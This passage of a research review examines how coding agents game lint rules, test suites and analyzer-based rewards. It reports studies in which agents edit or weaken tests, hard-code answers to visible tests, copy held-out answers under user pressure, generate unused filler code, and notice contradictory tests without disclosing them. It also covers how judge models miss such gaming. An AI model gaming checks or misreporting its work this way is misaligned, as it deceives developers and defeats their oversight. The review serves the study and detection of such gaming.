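Kadam cites REAL and one other study as evidence that analyzer-only rewards push models towards short or empty code, but in REAL's figures the damage depends heavily on the size of the model. The smallest model almost stopped solving tasks, while the larger ones lost only about three percentage points. Satisfying MyPy without gaming it may have been easy for them, since adding a missing annotation doesn't change what a program does. On one set of security tasks, the largest model solved slightly more after training on analyzer flags alone.

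The columns for solved tasks are a fair check on correctness because they come from tests on tasks outside the training set. The figures for code that MyPy did not flag come from the same tool that supplied the reward. They show that the models learned to write code it doesn't flag, but not that a programmer would find that code easier to maintain.

Kadam's reinforcement learning required code to pass tests and produce no analyzer findings. One of the two Gemma models still scored 7.7 points below a single call on HumanEval+. The other gained 3.7 points, which is within the margin of error.

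### A Pylint score as the only reward

Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Execution*, seem to contradict the result about empty programs. They trained diffusion language models, which write a program by filling in and refining all of it over several passes instead of going from left to right. With one such model, DiffuCoder, a reward based only on Pylint's overall score led to more correct programs than a reward based on tests:

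| Reward | HumanEval | MBPP | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 53.9 | 60.8 | 14.9 |
| Pylint score | 67.1 | 61.7 | 15.5 |
| Similarity to a reference solution | 65.7 | 60.2 | 13.8 |
| Answer contains code in the right format | 65.2 | 57.7 | 14.0 |
| Code parses | 52.0 | 58.3 | 7.3 |

The scores are percentages of tasks solved, and a task counts as solved only if three separate attempts all pass its tests. Ouyang and colleagues therefore measured success with tests rather than with the Pylint reward used in training, which makes the result more convincing than a higher Pylint score would be.

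They argue that tests give a weak model too little to learn from. If almost every program fails, almost every reward is zero, and a near miss scores the same as nonsense. Pylint's score varies even among programs that fail. But a reward for using the right format, which doesn't measure code quality, did nearly as well on HumanEval, so most of Pylint's advantage there may have little to do with its findings. On the other two benchmarks, Pylint's advantage over tests was less than one point, and a second model benefited less.

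The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) recommends tests as the main reward for program repair whenever a patch can be run, and other signals only to make the feedback less sparse or the training more stable. That advice fits both experiments, since an analyzer can help a model get started but is not safe as the only goal.

### Benchmarks that count satisfied rules

A benchmark can have the same problem as a reward if its score is the share of rules a program satisfies. Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-NFI*, built one from 188 merged pull requests that improved Python code without adding features. Its 92 rules cover five aspects of code, including error handling. If a program satisfies *P* of the *T* rules for an aspect, its score for that aspect is

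*S* = *P* / *T*,

and an agent's improvement is the score after its edit minus the score before.

Error handling has 12 rules, so each is worth about 8.3 percentage points. One forbids bare `except:` clauses. Since a rule is either satisfied or not, an agent that repairs nine of ten bare handlers gains nothing under that rule. Another rule allows at most three handlers. An agent could satisfy it, as it could a complexity limit, by merging handlers into one `except Exception`, unless another rule penalised the broad handler.

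Xue and colleagues reduce this risk in two ways. They give the agent a plain-language description of the task rather than a list of flags. Their benchmark also checks that the edit preserved important properties of the original code before it scores the rules. Only 70.0% of the best agent's valid outputs passed all of these checks. A benchmark that scored only the rules would have credited many of the other edits.

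Even the edits that developers had merged raised the score only slightly, which suggests that it captures little. For control flow and similar coding patterns, these edits improved the score by 1.5 on average, compared with 0.0 to 1.3 for the agents' edits. If these figures are percentage points, as they appear to be, the developers' edits satisfied about one more of the 14 rules in this category for every five tasks. Either most of the edits were worth little, or the rules didn't cover most of their value.

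### Judge models as an independent measure

A judge model can assess qualities of code that no rule describes, but it makes its own errors. Kadam cites a study in which models' readability ratings correlated with human ratings at only 0.25 for Java and 0.02 for Python. In another study, judge models changed their scores when researchers renamed variables or added comments. Judge models may also favour long answers or their own writing.

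Kadam's judge did better than that. Its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the average of two human raters, who had a correlation of 0.66 with each other. But the raters were Kadam and a colleague. The judge was Opus 5.5, one of the models under test, so Kadam added a second judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, which rated the loop's code below best-of-four's for three of the four models. The human raters found no clear difference, so the evidence that the loop's code is no better is stronger than the evidence that it is worse.

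Detecting gaming is harder than rating readability. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested how well models detect gaming in 517 records of coding sessions, 249 of which contained none. Its benchmark, TRACE, is unrelated to the detection method of the same name described earlier. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.5, generated the sessions, and three software engineers checked them.

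The benchmark sorts gaming into 54 types. Several concern the shape of code, such as restructuring a solution to meet a complexity threshold, gaming test coverage, adding excessive comments and adding type hints for show. Others involve changing the tests or writing code that works only for particular test cases.

The best detector, GPT-5.2, had an F1 score of 45% when it judged each session alone and 63% when it could compare several sessions at once. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into one figure, and a perfect detector scores 100%. Deshpande and colleagues tested models available in January 2026, so newer ones may do better.

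The models had more trouble with gaming that depends on what code means than with gaming visible in its form. This is a serious limit for exception rules. The `load_config` test with `match=".*"` is short and tidy, so a judge that rates readability is unlikely to mark it down. To notice the problem, the judge would have to work out which faulty programs would pass the test.

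## Experiments that compare visible tests with hidden ones

A passing test run is often the only evidence that a lint-driven edit did no harm, so the test result is a second proxy alongside the number of lint flags. To study how far test results can be trusted, researchers have given agents one set of tests and judged their programs with another, hidden set. They look for programs that pass every visible test but fail at least one hidden test.

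None of the experiments below involved a linter. They show how much a developer can learn from a passing run when the agent was working to get a pass.

### Features that work alone but fail together

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) had agents build 30 pieces of systems software. The reference programs range from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000 lines. For each task, the agent received a specification, unfinished starter code and an average of 59 visible tests. The finished program was then tested on a hidden suite with an average of 93 tests.

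The visible tests check one feature at a time, while the hidden tests combine features. In the SQL database task, for example, one visible test joins two tables and another groups rows, while a hidden test runs a query that does both. The specification requires such combinations, and the reference program passes both suites. The measure is the gap between the two scores:

Δ = (share of visible tests passed) − (share of hidden tests passed).

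Most agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their hidden scores varied widely. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, had gaps of roughly 43–48 percentage points between the two scores, depending on the procedure that chose which draft to refine. The largest gaps grew with task size. The 90th-percentile gap rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program (the paper's abstract gives 28), though length explained only about a fifth of the variation.

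Zhao and colleagues treat Δ as a measure of reward hacking, but they rarely found deliberate exploits when they inspected programs by hand. The most extreme exploit was in the C compiler task, where Codex wrote a 2,900-line table of stored answers to the visible tests. It passed 97% of those tests and none of the hidden ones. An earlier draft from the same run was a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure ranked drafts by their visible scores, so it placed the table above the compiler.

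Far more often, an agent had written features that worked separately but not together. One SQL database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its code for grouping rows could not find columns that came from a join. Zhao and colleagues don't consider this deliberate. Weaker models had larger gaps, which would also happen if they were simply worse at designing large programs. Δ therefore measures how much a visible score overstates a program's quality, without identifying the cause.

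Adding visible tests didn't reliably close the gap. When Zhao and colleagues added tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the SQL task but rose by 25 points on the C compiler task. More rounds of refinement didn't reliably close it either. In an earlier experiment by the same team on speeding up GPU code, the difference between the share of tasks that improved on the visible measure and the share that improved in realistic use grew from 26 percentage points after 10 steps to 58 after 100.

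Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 186,000-line C compiler under human supervision, using a well-known suite of more than 900 test programs, all of which the compiler passes. On SpecBench, which was not used in its development, the compiler passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Nearly all the hidden failures involved invalid programs that a compiler must reject, such as one that calls a function with too many arguments. The compiler silently accepted them because the suite used to develop it checks only that valid programs run correctly. This case is especially relevant to exception rules because the lenient version of `load_config`, which treats a malformed file as an empty one, would likewise pass a suite that contained only valid settings files.

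### Tests that contradict the specification

A program can fail hidden tests because its author did honest but poor work. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) tried to rule this out by making tests that no correct program should pass. They used a language model to alter the tests for tasks from SWE-bench and LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems. A "one-off" alteration changes the expected result of one test so that the test contradicts the task description. A "conflicting" alteration keeps the original test and adds a copy that expects a different result. In the main prompt, they told agents to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if they found a faulty test, so a pass should indicate that the agent took a shortcut.

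Ozer and Nti (2026) applied the same idea to newer models in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*. They wrote 20 small Python tasks with five tests each, one of which contradicted the specification. For example, the palindrome function should ignore case and punctuation, but one test requires it to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". They counted a run as cheating if the agent edited the test file or its program passed the contradictory test.

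The table combines their results with the one-off SWE-bench rates from *ImpossibleBench*:

| Model | Experiment | Runs with a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | ImpossibleBench, October 2025 | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | ImpossibleBench, October 2025 | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | ImpossibleBench, October 2025 | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | ImpossibleBench, October 2025 | 48% |
| o3 | ImpossibleBench, October 2025 | 39% |
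| GPT-5.6 Sol | Ozer and Nti, October 2026 | 86% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | Ozer and Nti, October 2026 | 69% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Ozer and Nti, October 2026 | 65% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Ozer and Nti, October 2026 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Ozer and Nti, October 2026 | 0% |

The two experiments used different tasks and prompts, so the table doesn't show a trend over time. The type of task alone can change the rate a lot. GPT-5's rate was 2.9% on the one-off LiveCodeBench problems.

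Agents in ImpossibleBench took four kinds of shortcut. They edited the tests, changed how the program compares values, made it answer repeated calls differently, or wrote special cases for the test's input. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 used all four, while more than 79% of the shortcuts by Claude models and Qwen3-Coder were edits to tests. Making the tests read-only prevents such edits, but this doesn't work when the linter has flagged a handler in a test, because the agent has to edit the test to fix it.

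Passing an altered test doesn't always prove that an agent took a shortcut. One altered test, from the astronomy library Astropy, checks for an exception much as the `pytest.raises` examples above do. It requires the exception's message to contain `random_attr`, and the added check requires `prop` as well. pytest only searches the message for each pattern, so a legitimate program could pass by mentioning both names. Zhong and colleagues discarded altered SWE-bench tests that the original fix or the unchanged program could pass, but that filter would not catch a case like this.

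### What the instructions changed

Zhong and colleagues found that GPT-5 took shortcuts less often under a stricter prompt in both experiments. The rate fell from 92% to 1% on the conflicting LiveCodeBench problems, but only from 66% to 54% on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks.

Letting agents stop and ask for a person reduced the rate of shortcuts on those SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, but the reduction was much smaller for Claude Opus 4.1. The equivalent in lint cleanup would be to let the agent leave a flag in place and explain why. Allowing several submissions instead raised the rate of shortcuts on the conflicting tasks from 33% to 38%, averaged over all models, and the pass rate on ordinary SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%.

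When Ozer and Nti added one sentence giving the specification priority over the tests, none of the seven models they tested cheated in 280 further runs. Without that sentence, two of the models had cheated in 69% and 100% of their runs. The original prompt told agents to follow the specification, but it also said that the task would be accepted once all the tests passed. The high rates may therefore partly reflect how the models resolved that conflict.

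But confusion doesn't explain everything. GPT-5.6 Sol, Qwen3.7-Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro recognised the conflict in their reasoning in 95% of episodes, but clearly disclosed it in only 27%. A developer who reads only the final report would often not learn that a test was wrong.

"Make the linter pass" is the same kind of acceptance condition. A sentence saying that a handler's purpose matters more than the number of flags might work equally well, but neither experiment tested this.

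### Repeated demands for a better score

In *Chasing the Public Score*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026) studied users who watch a score and keep asking for a better one. They gave 13 agents 34 machine-learning tasks, three times each, for 1,326 runs. Each task was to build a model that makes predictions, such as which passengers survived the Titanic. The agent's folder contained the correct answers for a public test set, and the researchers kept a private test set hidden. After each of up to 30 rounds, a simulated user reported the public score and demanded a higher one.

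In *Chasing the Public Score*, an exploit means using the public answers to raise the score, either by copying them or by training or tuning a model on them. The abstract reports 403 runs with an exploit, about 30% of the total. The conclusion gives 462, but 403 fits the paper's rates for individual model families. GPT models exploited the answers in 61.0% of runs and mostly copied them. Claude models did so in 27.3% of runs and more often trained on them.

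To vary the pressure, Chen and colleagues changed the tone of the user's messages:

| Tone | Runs with an exploit by round 5 | Average round of first exploit | Private performance (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite | 25.0% | 19.67 | 0.92 |
| Firm | 58.3% | 8.17 | 0.44 |
| Insistent (the default) | 75.0% | 4.08 | 0.33 |
| Hostile | 41.7% | 12.17 | 0.31 |

Private performance is the agent's rank on the hidden data. As the messages went from polite to insistent, exploits came earlier and private performance fell, but the hostile messages did not fit this pattern. Each row contains only 12 runs, because each of the four agents ran once on each of the three tasks, so the difference between 25% and 75% is six runs.

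Prompts that discouraged exploits also reduced them, again in groups of 12 runs. With the default prompt, all 12 runs contained an exploit. With a reminder that the answers belonged to a held-out test set, nine did. With an explicit ban on using those answers for training, tuning or prediction, one did.

Ozer and Nti also tested pressure, in the form of repeated failure and a threat of shutdown. Neither pressure nor telling agents that a human auditor would review every change had a statistically significant effect after they corrected for multiple tests. Their agents submitted each task once, while those in the other experiment faced new demands in each round, which may explain why the results differed.

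Chen and colleagues found that agents with better private performance exploited the answers more often (a rank correlation of 0.77 after five rounds). In SpecBench, by contrast, stronger models had smaller gaps, but SpecBench's gap also counts programs that fail because the model couldn't design them well, and stronger models write fewer of those.

### Existing tasks whose tests accept wrong patches

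*ImpossibleBench* altered the tests to set a trap. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) instead measured how often existing tasks' tests accept a wrong patch. An attacking model read the issue, the tests and the beginning of the reference fix, then wrote patches meant to pass the tests without solving the issue. Another model wrote small scripts that ran each passing patch and the reference fix on the same inputs. A task counted as hackable if a passing patch behaved differently from the reference fix on at least one input.

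With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, 11 of 49 tasks (22.4%) from SWE-bench Verified were hackable. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, the average over three runs was 57.8%. The tests were the same, so the rate depends on how well the attacker searches for code that they accept, and a better attacker might find more hackable tasks. Not every difference is an error, and on inputs that the issue described, the rates were 8.2% and 21.8%. In R2E-Gym, a set of tasks for training agents, between two and four of the 16 tasks that could be judged were hackable.

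Rajan also examined patches from agents that had not been asked to write wrong ones. The patches came from SWE-smith, a collection of repositories with deliberately inserted bugs. Its makers trained a model on runs in which an agent's patch passed the tests, so any wrong patch that passed became a training example. Rajan ran 873 of these patches alongside the reference fixes, leaving out patches that were identical to the reference. On an input described in the issue, 19.4% behaved differently from the reference fix. A reviewing model classified 6.9% of the 873 as wrong fixes, and the others as harmless or unclear. With a second model's review taken into account, the figure is between 6.4% and 10.5%, though no person checked the verdicts.

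One of the wrong patches had a special case for the exact input in the test. Another loaded only 400 of a library's 589 lexers, the components that split source code into tokens. Both passed the tests, though the first looks like gaming and the second could be a mistake.

Stricter tests can reject correct code. When a model wrote tests to block the wrong SWE-bench patches, 61.9% of those tests also failed on the reference fix. In the worked example, an agent escaped `.*` to satisfy a linter, which made the test reject the correct program.

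### How far the results carry over to lint cleanup

The rates on impossible tasks measure what agents do when they cannot succeed honestly. Most lint flags can be fixed honestly, and when one can't, a developer can allow a suppression or leave the flag in place. A rate of 76% or 86% therefore shouldn't be taken as an estimate of how often agents game lint rules.

Lint cleanup can still produce an impossible task. If `load_config` has the `TypeError` bug and the agent may change only the tests, every edit that follows the rules leaves the bug hidden. An honest agent would have to report the bug and return a failing test, as the agents in ImpossibleBench should have done.

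A flag count also resembles the public score in the pressure study, because a user can watch either one and keep asking for improvement. But honest work can often bring a flag count to zero, whereas it rarely produces a model that predicts perfectly.

There is also evidence that models take shortcuts on tasks that were not built to be impossible. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the evaluation organisation METR recorded a higher rate of cheating for GPT-5.6 Sol than for any other publicly tested model. The model exploited bugs in the test environment and extracted hidden solutions. METR's estimate of how long a task the model could complete ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR treated those attempts. However, these evaluations tested the limits of the model's ability, and a typical lint edit is much easier.

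The SWE-smith patches are closer to everyday work because nobody designed the tasks to tempt the agent into cheating or asked it for an exploit. Rajan's 6.9% is the same order of magnitude as the roughly 3% of accepted edits that Joos and colleagues judged incorrect in their sample of cleared Java warnings. Neither figure separates gaming from honest mistakes or comes from a study of exception handlers.

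### When nothing turns red

Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?*, studied a problem that requires no temptation at all. They collected 314 changes from ten open-source Java projects, applied each change to the program and left the tests as they were. The agent then had to find the tests that needed updating, revise them and add any that were missing. Shang and colleagues compared its choices with the developers' own edits and sorted the affected tests into three groups:

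- breaking tests, which fail after the change;
- stale tests, which still pass but no longer properly check the updated behaviour;
- missing tests, which the developer added to cover new behaviour.

| Kind of test | Finding the test (F1) | Quality of the update |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking | 59.9% | 72.7% |
| Missing | 52.9% | 60.7% |
| Stale | 35.8% | 65.0% |

These are averages over seven combinations of agent software and model, including Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.3 Codex. The update score combines whether the tests run and pass, which changed code they cover and how closely they resemble the developer's version. Stale tests were the hardest to find but not the hardest to update. The agents' main difficulty was noticing that a passing test needed updating.

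One change altered how jsoup, a library for processing HTML, indents its output. Three tests failed, and the three agents that Shang and colleagues examined closely repaired them all. Another test still passed because it removed line breaks before comparing the output. The developer rewrote that test to check the new formatting, but none of the agents changed it. Codex left it alone because, according to its log, it ran tests, repaired the failures, and stopped when everything passed and the changed code had enough coverage. The prompt included a warning that passing tests were not sufficient and a suggestion to check coverage, but a stale test can run every changed line without checking the result.

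The measure has a weakness, because an agent loses marks for improving a test that the developer left alone. But the agents also missed most of the stale tests that the developers updated, finding 42.2% on average. A simple script that looked for tests calling the changed code found 59.1%, but fewer than 2% of its suggestions were right.

An agent can also remove program code without failing the visible tests. *SWE-Shift* (2026) describes a case in which GPT-5.6 Sol was working on an issue in Django, a web framework, when a collaborator added a programming interface. The agent used the interface at first, then removed it while finishing its fix. All 39 original tests passed, and only a separate check for the collaborator's work revealed the loss.

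An agent can make a test stale by following a lint rule. Suppose `load_config` originally raised a plain `Exception`, which Pylint's W0719 flags, and the project had this test:

```python
def test_rejects_malformed_file():
    with pytest.raises(Exception, match="line"):
        load_config("broken.json")
```

An agent clears the flag by making the function raise `ConfigError` with the same message. This is a good edit, and the test still passes. But callers now rely on `ConfigError`, and the test doesn't check for it. If somebody later changes the class to `ValueError`, those callers won't catch the exception and the test will still pass. B017 doesn't flag the test, because the test has a `match` pattern.

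An edit to a test can also reduce what the test checks without causing a failure, even if the program doesn't change. An agent that looks for problems only when a test fails has no reason to return to the `suppress` edit from the worked example. It may even undo the intended edit if that edit exposes a bug and makes the test fail.

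## Pull-request counts and case reports from real projects

Few reports from real projects directly concern exception rules. The closest are two proposals to replace bare `except:` handlers. The larger studies count related things, such as tests that lose their oracle and changed lines that no test runs.

Even thorough tests can miss a badly narrowed handler. Suppose a developer asks an agent to narrow an `except Exception` handler, and the agent lists several exception types, including `RuntimeError`, where the code calls for only one. Python raises `RuntimeError` for errors that fit no other category, and `NotImplementedError` is a subclass of it. A handler that catches `RuntimeError` can therefore hide a call to an unimplemented method.

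The project's tests will probably still pass. A test of error handling usually triggers an error and checks that the program copes, and a handler with a long list of exception classes copes with everything that a handler with one class does. A test would detect a surplus class only if it raised that exception and required it to escape, and few programmers write such tests. If the agent names too few classes, a test may well fail. An agent that works until the tests pass therefore has a reason to add classes but none to remove them.

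### Swapping a bare `except:` for `except Exception`

Choosing exception types was difficult before coding agents existed. In August 2022, llazzaro opened a pull request, *lint* (2022), to turn on E722, the rule against bare handlers, for Bitcoin Core, the main software of the Bitcoin network. A pull request is a set of changes that a project's maintainers review before merging. This one changed ten files, mostly tests, and replaced each bare `except:` with `except Exception:`.

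A reviewer, luke-jr, supported the goal but wanted specific exceptions instead. llazzaro spent some hours working out which ones the code could raise, and by October had found them for all but two handlers. One handler now caught `JSONRPCException`, `ConnectionResetError`, `OSError` and `ValueError`. Listing `ConnectionResetError` was redundant because it is a subclass of `OSError`.

Narrowing the handlers also introduced new mistakes. In one draft, llazzaro forgot to import `JSONRPCException`, which a second reviewer spotted. Python looks up the names after `except` only when an exception occurs, so the code would have run normally until the first error and then raised a `NameError`. The same draft also dropped a `break` statement from a loop, which made the automated checks time out.

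In February 2023, a maintainer, maflcko, asked whether the specific exceptions were worth the trouble. To check them, a reviewer would have to read every function that the `try` block calls, directly or indirectly. The swap to `except Exception` is much easier to review because it changes the outcome only for the few exceptions outside that class, such as `KeyboardInterrupt`. llazzaro agreed and restored the original edit, which the maintainers merged.

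The edit partly serves E722's purpose, because users can stop the program with Ctrl-C again. But the broad handler can still hide bugs, and in a project that enables BLE001, the edit would replace an E722 warning with a BLE001 warning. The maintainers made this choice openly and for a sensible reason. Their discussion shows that a narrow handler takes more work for the maintainer to review, as well as for the agent to write, so a busy maintainer may also prefer the broad one.

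mango766, in *fix*, made the same swap across ten files of a LangGenius project in March 2026. The commit lists Claude Opus 4.6 as a co-author, so this is not a purely human example. The description calls the change mechanical. It also answers a narrow complaint, that bare handlers catch `SystemExit` and `KeyboardInterrupt`, and `except Exception` fixes exactly that.

A review bot, Gemini Code Assist, commented favorably on the change but suggested narrower exception handling in nine places. One was a function that checks whether a file exists in Amazon's S3 storage and returns `False` after any exception. Both before and after the swap, it therefore reports a file as missing when the credentials are wrong. The bot suggested returning `False` only for error code 404 and re-raising everything else. The pull request did not work out which exceptions to catch. Some of the bot's suggestions may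 be wrong, but they show that a model could find plausible exception types by reading the code.

### A course with a target of 100,000 lines

People can also use an agent to game a numeric target when the agent would not have started doing so itself. *Is This Code Mine?* (Pinto, de Freitas and Ribeiro, 2026) studied a university assignment in which 18 pairs of students had one week to build an application of at least 100,000 lines of code with coding agents. This is a crude rule about code shape, since the counting tool leaves out blank lines and comments but counts every other line regardless of what it does.

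The median project reached 11,115 lines. Three teams met the target, all with generated code that their applications never used:

| Project | Lines counted | Filler and the scripts that wrote it | Contents of the filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeliveryFast | 137,733 | 136,991 | Thousands of functions that return bits of a web page |
| Trim | 201,848 | 195,137 | 13,000 tests that import no application code |
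| UmbraTrail | 196,302 | 67,850 | Content files that the game never loads |

A typical test in Trim checks that 179 is at most 1,000. Because the tests don't use the application's code, they pass on every version of it, including an empty one. In the terms of the worked example, their acceptance set is the same as with no tests. Trim would still have ranked far above every other project on a dashboard that counted passing tests.

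The agents responded differently to the line-count target. When a student on the DeliveryFast team told the agent that the project needed 100,000 lines and asked what to do, it proposed automatic generation and wrote the script. When the student asked again, the agent raised the output from 1,500 to 4,000 functions per file, without noting that the application would never use them. UmbraTrail's agent warned that numbered files created only to reach the target would be artificial inflation, but the team added its filler a day later. The ElectionOps team told its agent that the line count should follow from real growth. That project stopped at 79,741 lines, and Pinto and colleagues found no filler in it.

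The incentive was a grade worth 30% of the course, and the students decided what to submit. Pinto and colleagues conclude that, with agents, gaming the rules took only a prompt. Their audit was helped by unusually candid evidence, such as a commit message that read "volumetric code to reach the cloc target" (cloc is the counting tool). Developers who wanted to hide an empty edit would leave less evidence. The UmbraTrail team did try to hide the order of its work, by replacing its project history with one in which specifications appeared to predate the code.

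### How often modified tests lose their oracle

Counts over many projects can show how common the behavior in case reports is. The largest count, in *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026), concerns tests. It covers 114,134 pull requests that 391 Java projects merged between January 2025 and April 2026. The paper classed 18,375 as agent-supported because an agent had left a trace, such as its name in a branch or among a commit's authors. The other 95,759 had no such trace, but agents may have been used in some of them too.

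For each test that a pull request modified, a program looked for an oracle before and after the change. An oracle could be an assertion in the test's own body, a check on how the tested code used a mock (another word for a test double), or an annotation that declares an expected exception. A test counted as having lost its oracle if it had at least one of these before the change and none afterwards.

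| | Agent-supported | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Modified tests | 57,858 | 336,752 |
| Tests that lost their oracle | 458 | 1,658 |
| Share | 0.79% | 0.49% |

Agents seem to do worse here, but Milanese and colleagues draw no conclusion in either direction. Most pull requests lost no oracles and a few lost many, so a handful of projects can largely determine the totals. Comparing agents with people within each project, the researchers estimated an odds ratio of 0.008 for a typical project, which would mean that agents almost never lose an oracle. But a single average describes the projects poorly, because agents lost oracles more often than people did in an estimated 22% of them, and the difference was statistically clear in seven of those.

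Other results from the same data suggest that agents do not routinely gut test suites. Agent-supported pull requests deleted tests less often than human ones of the same size in the same project. Among pull requests that changed only tests, the model's estimated share with a deletion was 4.6% for agents and 8.1% for people. Of the new tests that agents helped add, 6.4% had no oracle, compared with 10.6% of the human ones. Part of that gap may arise because people use helper functions more and the program ignored assertions inside them.

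Milanese and colleagues also ran a detector of test smells, which are signs of poor test design. One smell, Exception Catching Throwing, covers tests that catch or throw exceptions by hand instead of leaving that to the testing library. Among pull requests that added tests, agent-supported ones increased this smell less than human ones did. The difference disappeared when the researchers compared individual tests, so it is weak evidence that agents handle exceptions in tests better than humans do.

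### Weakened tests that the count misses

An edit can make a test much weaker without removing its oracle. JUnit, the usual testing library for Java, has a counterpart of `pytest.raises` called `assertThrows`. Under the definition that Milanese and colleagues used, the edits from the `load_config` example would count roughly as follows, if the test has no other checks:

| Edit to a Java test | Programs the test accepts | Counts as a lost oracle |
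|---|---|---|
| `assertThrows(ConfigError.class, …)` becomes `assertThrows(Exception.class, …)` | More | No |
| `@Test(expected = ConfigError.class)` becomes `@Test(expected = Exception.class)` | More | No |
| The call stays, but a `catch` block now discards every exception | More | Yes |
| Somebody deletes the test | More | No, because the test no longer exists |
| The assertion moves into a helper function | The same | Yes |

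The count misses edits that widen the expected exception type, because `assertThrows` is still an assertion whichever class it names. The study also recorded added and removed assertions, but widening `ConfigError` to `Exception` and narrowing `Exception` to `ConfigError` both appear there as one addition and one removal. Milanese and colleagues point out that these records do not distinguish edits that made a test stricter from edits that made it weaker. The 0.79% figure therefore leaves out the edits that matter most for exception rules and includes some harmless ones.

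The sample also leaves out everything that projects rejected. Earlier research cited by Milanese and colleagues found that maintainers accept fewer pull requests from agents than from people. If reviewers reject pull requests that weaken tests, or have them repaired before merging, the data won't include those edits. The researchers compared the code before and after each merge, so they missed any test that an agent weakened and then restored before the merge. Merged work is the right sample for studying what ends up in projects, but it can understate what agents attempt.

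The size of the understatement depends on how carefully people review. The projects in this sample were mostly small, with a median of three GitHub stars and three contributors. The median time from opening to merge was about 36 minutes for agent-supported pull requests and 9.7 hours for human ones. Some maintainers may have checked the agent's work before opening the pull request, but a review that short leaves little time to trace which exceptions a function can raise, which took llazzaro hours.

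### Edits that no test runs

A compliant edit has to leave the visible tests passing, but this means little if the tests never run the edited lines. Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026), in *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, measured how often this happens. They took merged pull requests by five coding agents, removed any changes the agents had made to tests, and ran each project's existing suite.

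In 1,079 of 1,664 Python pull requests (64.8%), the existing tests ran none of the lines that the agent had changed. Existing tests covered 27.0% of all changed lines in Python, compared with 61.5% in Java. The agent's own tests raised coverage of the changed lines in only 22.5% of the 605 Python pull requests that changed both program code and tests. In most of the others, the agent had added tests that ran different code.

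Error handling had some of the lowest coverage. Tests missed 81.0% of the added Python lines in `try` and `except` constructs, compared with 63.1% of assignments. For Java the figure was 86.0%, but the sample was only 43 lines. An agent that narrows a handler in untested code can name almost any exception class, and the tests will still pass whether it writes `except ConfigError`, a long tuple, or a class that the code never raises.

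These figures cover only the projects that the researchers could build and run, which for Python was 34 of 55. The pull requests also contained all kinds of changes, so 64.8% isn't the share of lint edits that go untested. Clearing lint flags means editing old code, which may have better test coverage than the new features that make up much of the sample.

Even when tests run the handler, a mock can stop them from checking it properly. Suppose `start_server` from the worked example is in a module called `server`, and an agent has narrowed its handler to `ConfigError`. The agent then adds this test:

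```python
def test_bad_settings_give_defaults(monkeypatch):
    def broken(path):
        raise ConfigError("line 3")
    monkeypatch.setattr(server, "load_config", broken)
    assert server.start_server("settings.json").config == DEFAULTS
```

`monkeypatch` is a pytest tool that replaces `load_config` with `broken` during the test. The test runs the handler, and coverage and the pass rate look good. But the agent chose both the exception the handler catches and the one the mock raises, so the test only confirms that the two match. If the real `load_config` raises `UnicodeDecodeError` on a damaged file, the server still crashes.

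Agents may write tests like this more often than people do. Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, analysed more than 1.2 million commits from 2025 in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript projects. Among commits that changed tests, 36% of those by agents added mocks, compared with 26% of the others. A commit counted as adding mocks if it introduced a name containing a word such as "mock", "stub" or "fake". Hora and Robbes checked 100 of these commits by hand and found that 94 did add a mock.

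Their comparison pools commits from different projects, and some kinds of software need more mocks than others. Milanese and colleagues compared tests within the same Java project and detected no difference in how often new tests created mocks, but their interval was wide and they counted tests instead of commits. A higher rate of mocking would not in itself be gaming, because replacing a mail server or a payment service in a test is normal practice. Neither study checked whether the mocks behaved like the real code.

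### Warnings and silently absorbed errors

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He et al., 2026), as summarised by Milanese and colleagues, compared projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, with similar projects that did not. It measured how much each group changed over the same period, so that trends affecting both would cancel out. Adopters produced code much faster for a while, but their static-analysis warnings and code complexity rose and stayed higher. If agents generally wrote code to please linters, the adopters' warnings should have fallen.

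This is consistent with the experiments in which agents cut their complexity scores almost to zero, because those agents saw the scores and had a target. Agents without a target apparently add warnings. A team that later asks an agent to clear the backlog of warnings creates the pressure that makes gaming likely.

In *AIRA*, Parris (2026) used a scanner of the same name to look for code that hides its own failures. One of the scanner's 15 checks covers broad handlers that swallow exceptions, and another looks for functions that report success after a critical step has failed. In Parris's example of the second, a function tries to save data, logs a warning when that fails, and still returns the status "ok".

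The largest comparison covered 955 files attributed to AI and 955 human control files in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript. The AI files averaged 0.435 high-severity findings each, 1.80 times the human average of 0.242, and their average was higher in all three languages. An earlier comparison of 300 files in each group gave a ratio of 1.32.

Parris suggests that training is the cause, because people who rate a model's code penalize crashes more than wrong results, and the model learns to keep programs running. Agents would then tend to write broad exception handlers even before any linter was involved. The scans can't test this explanation because they compare finished files and don't vary how a model was trained.

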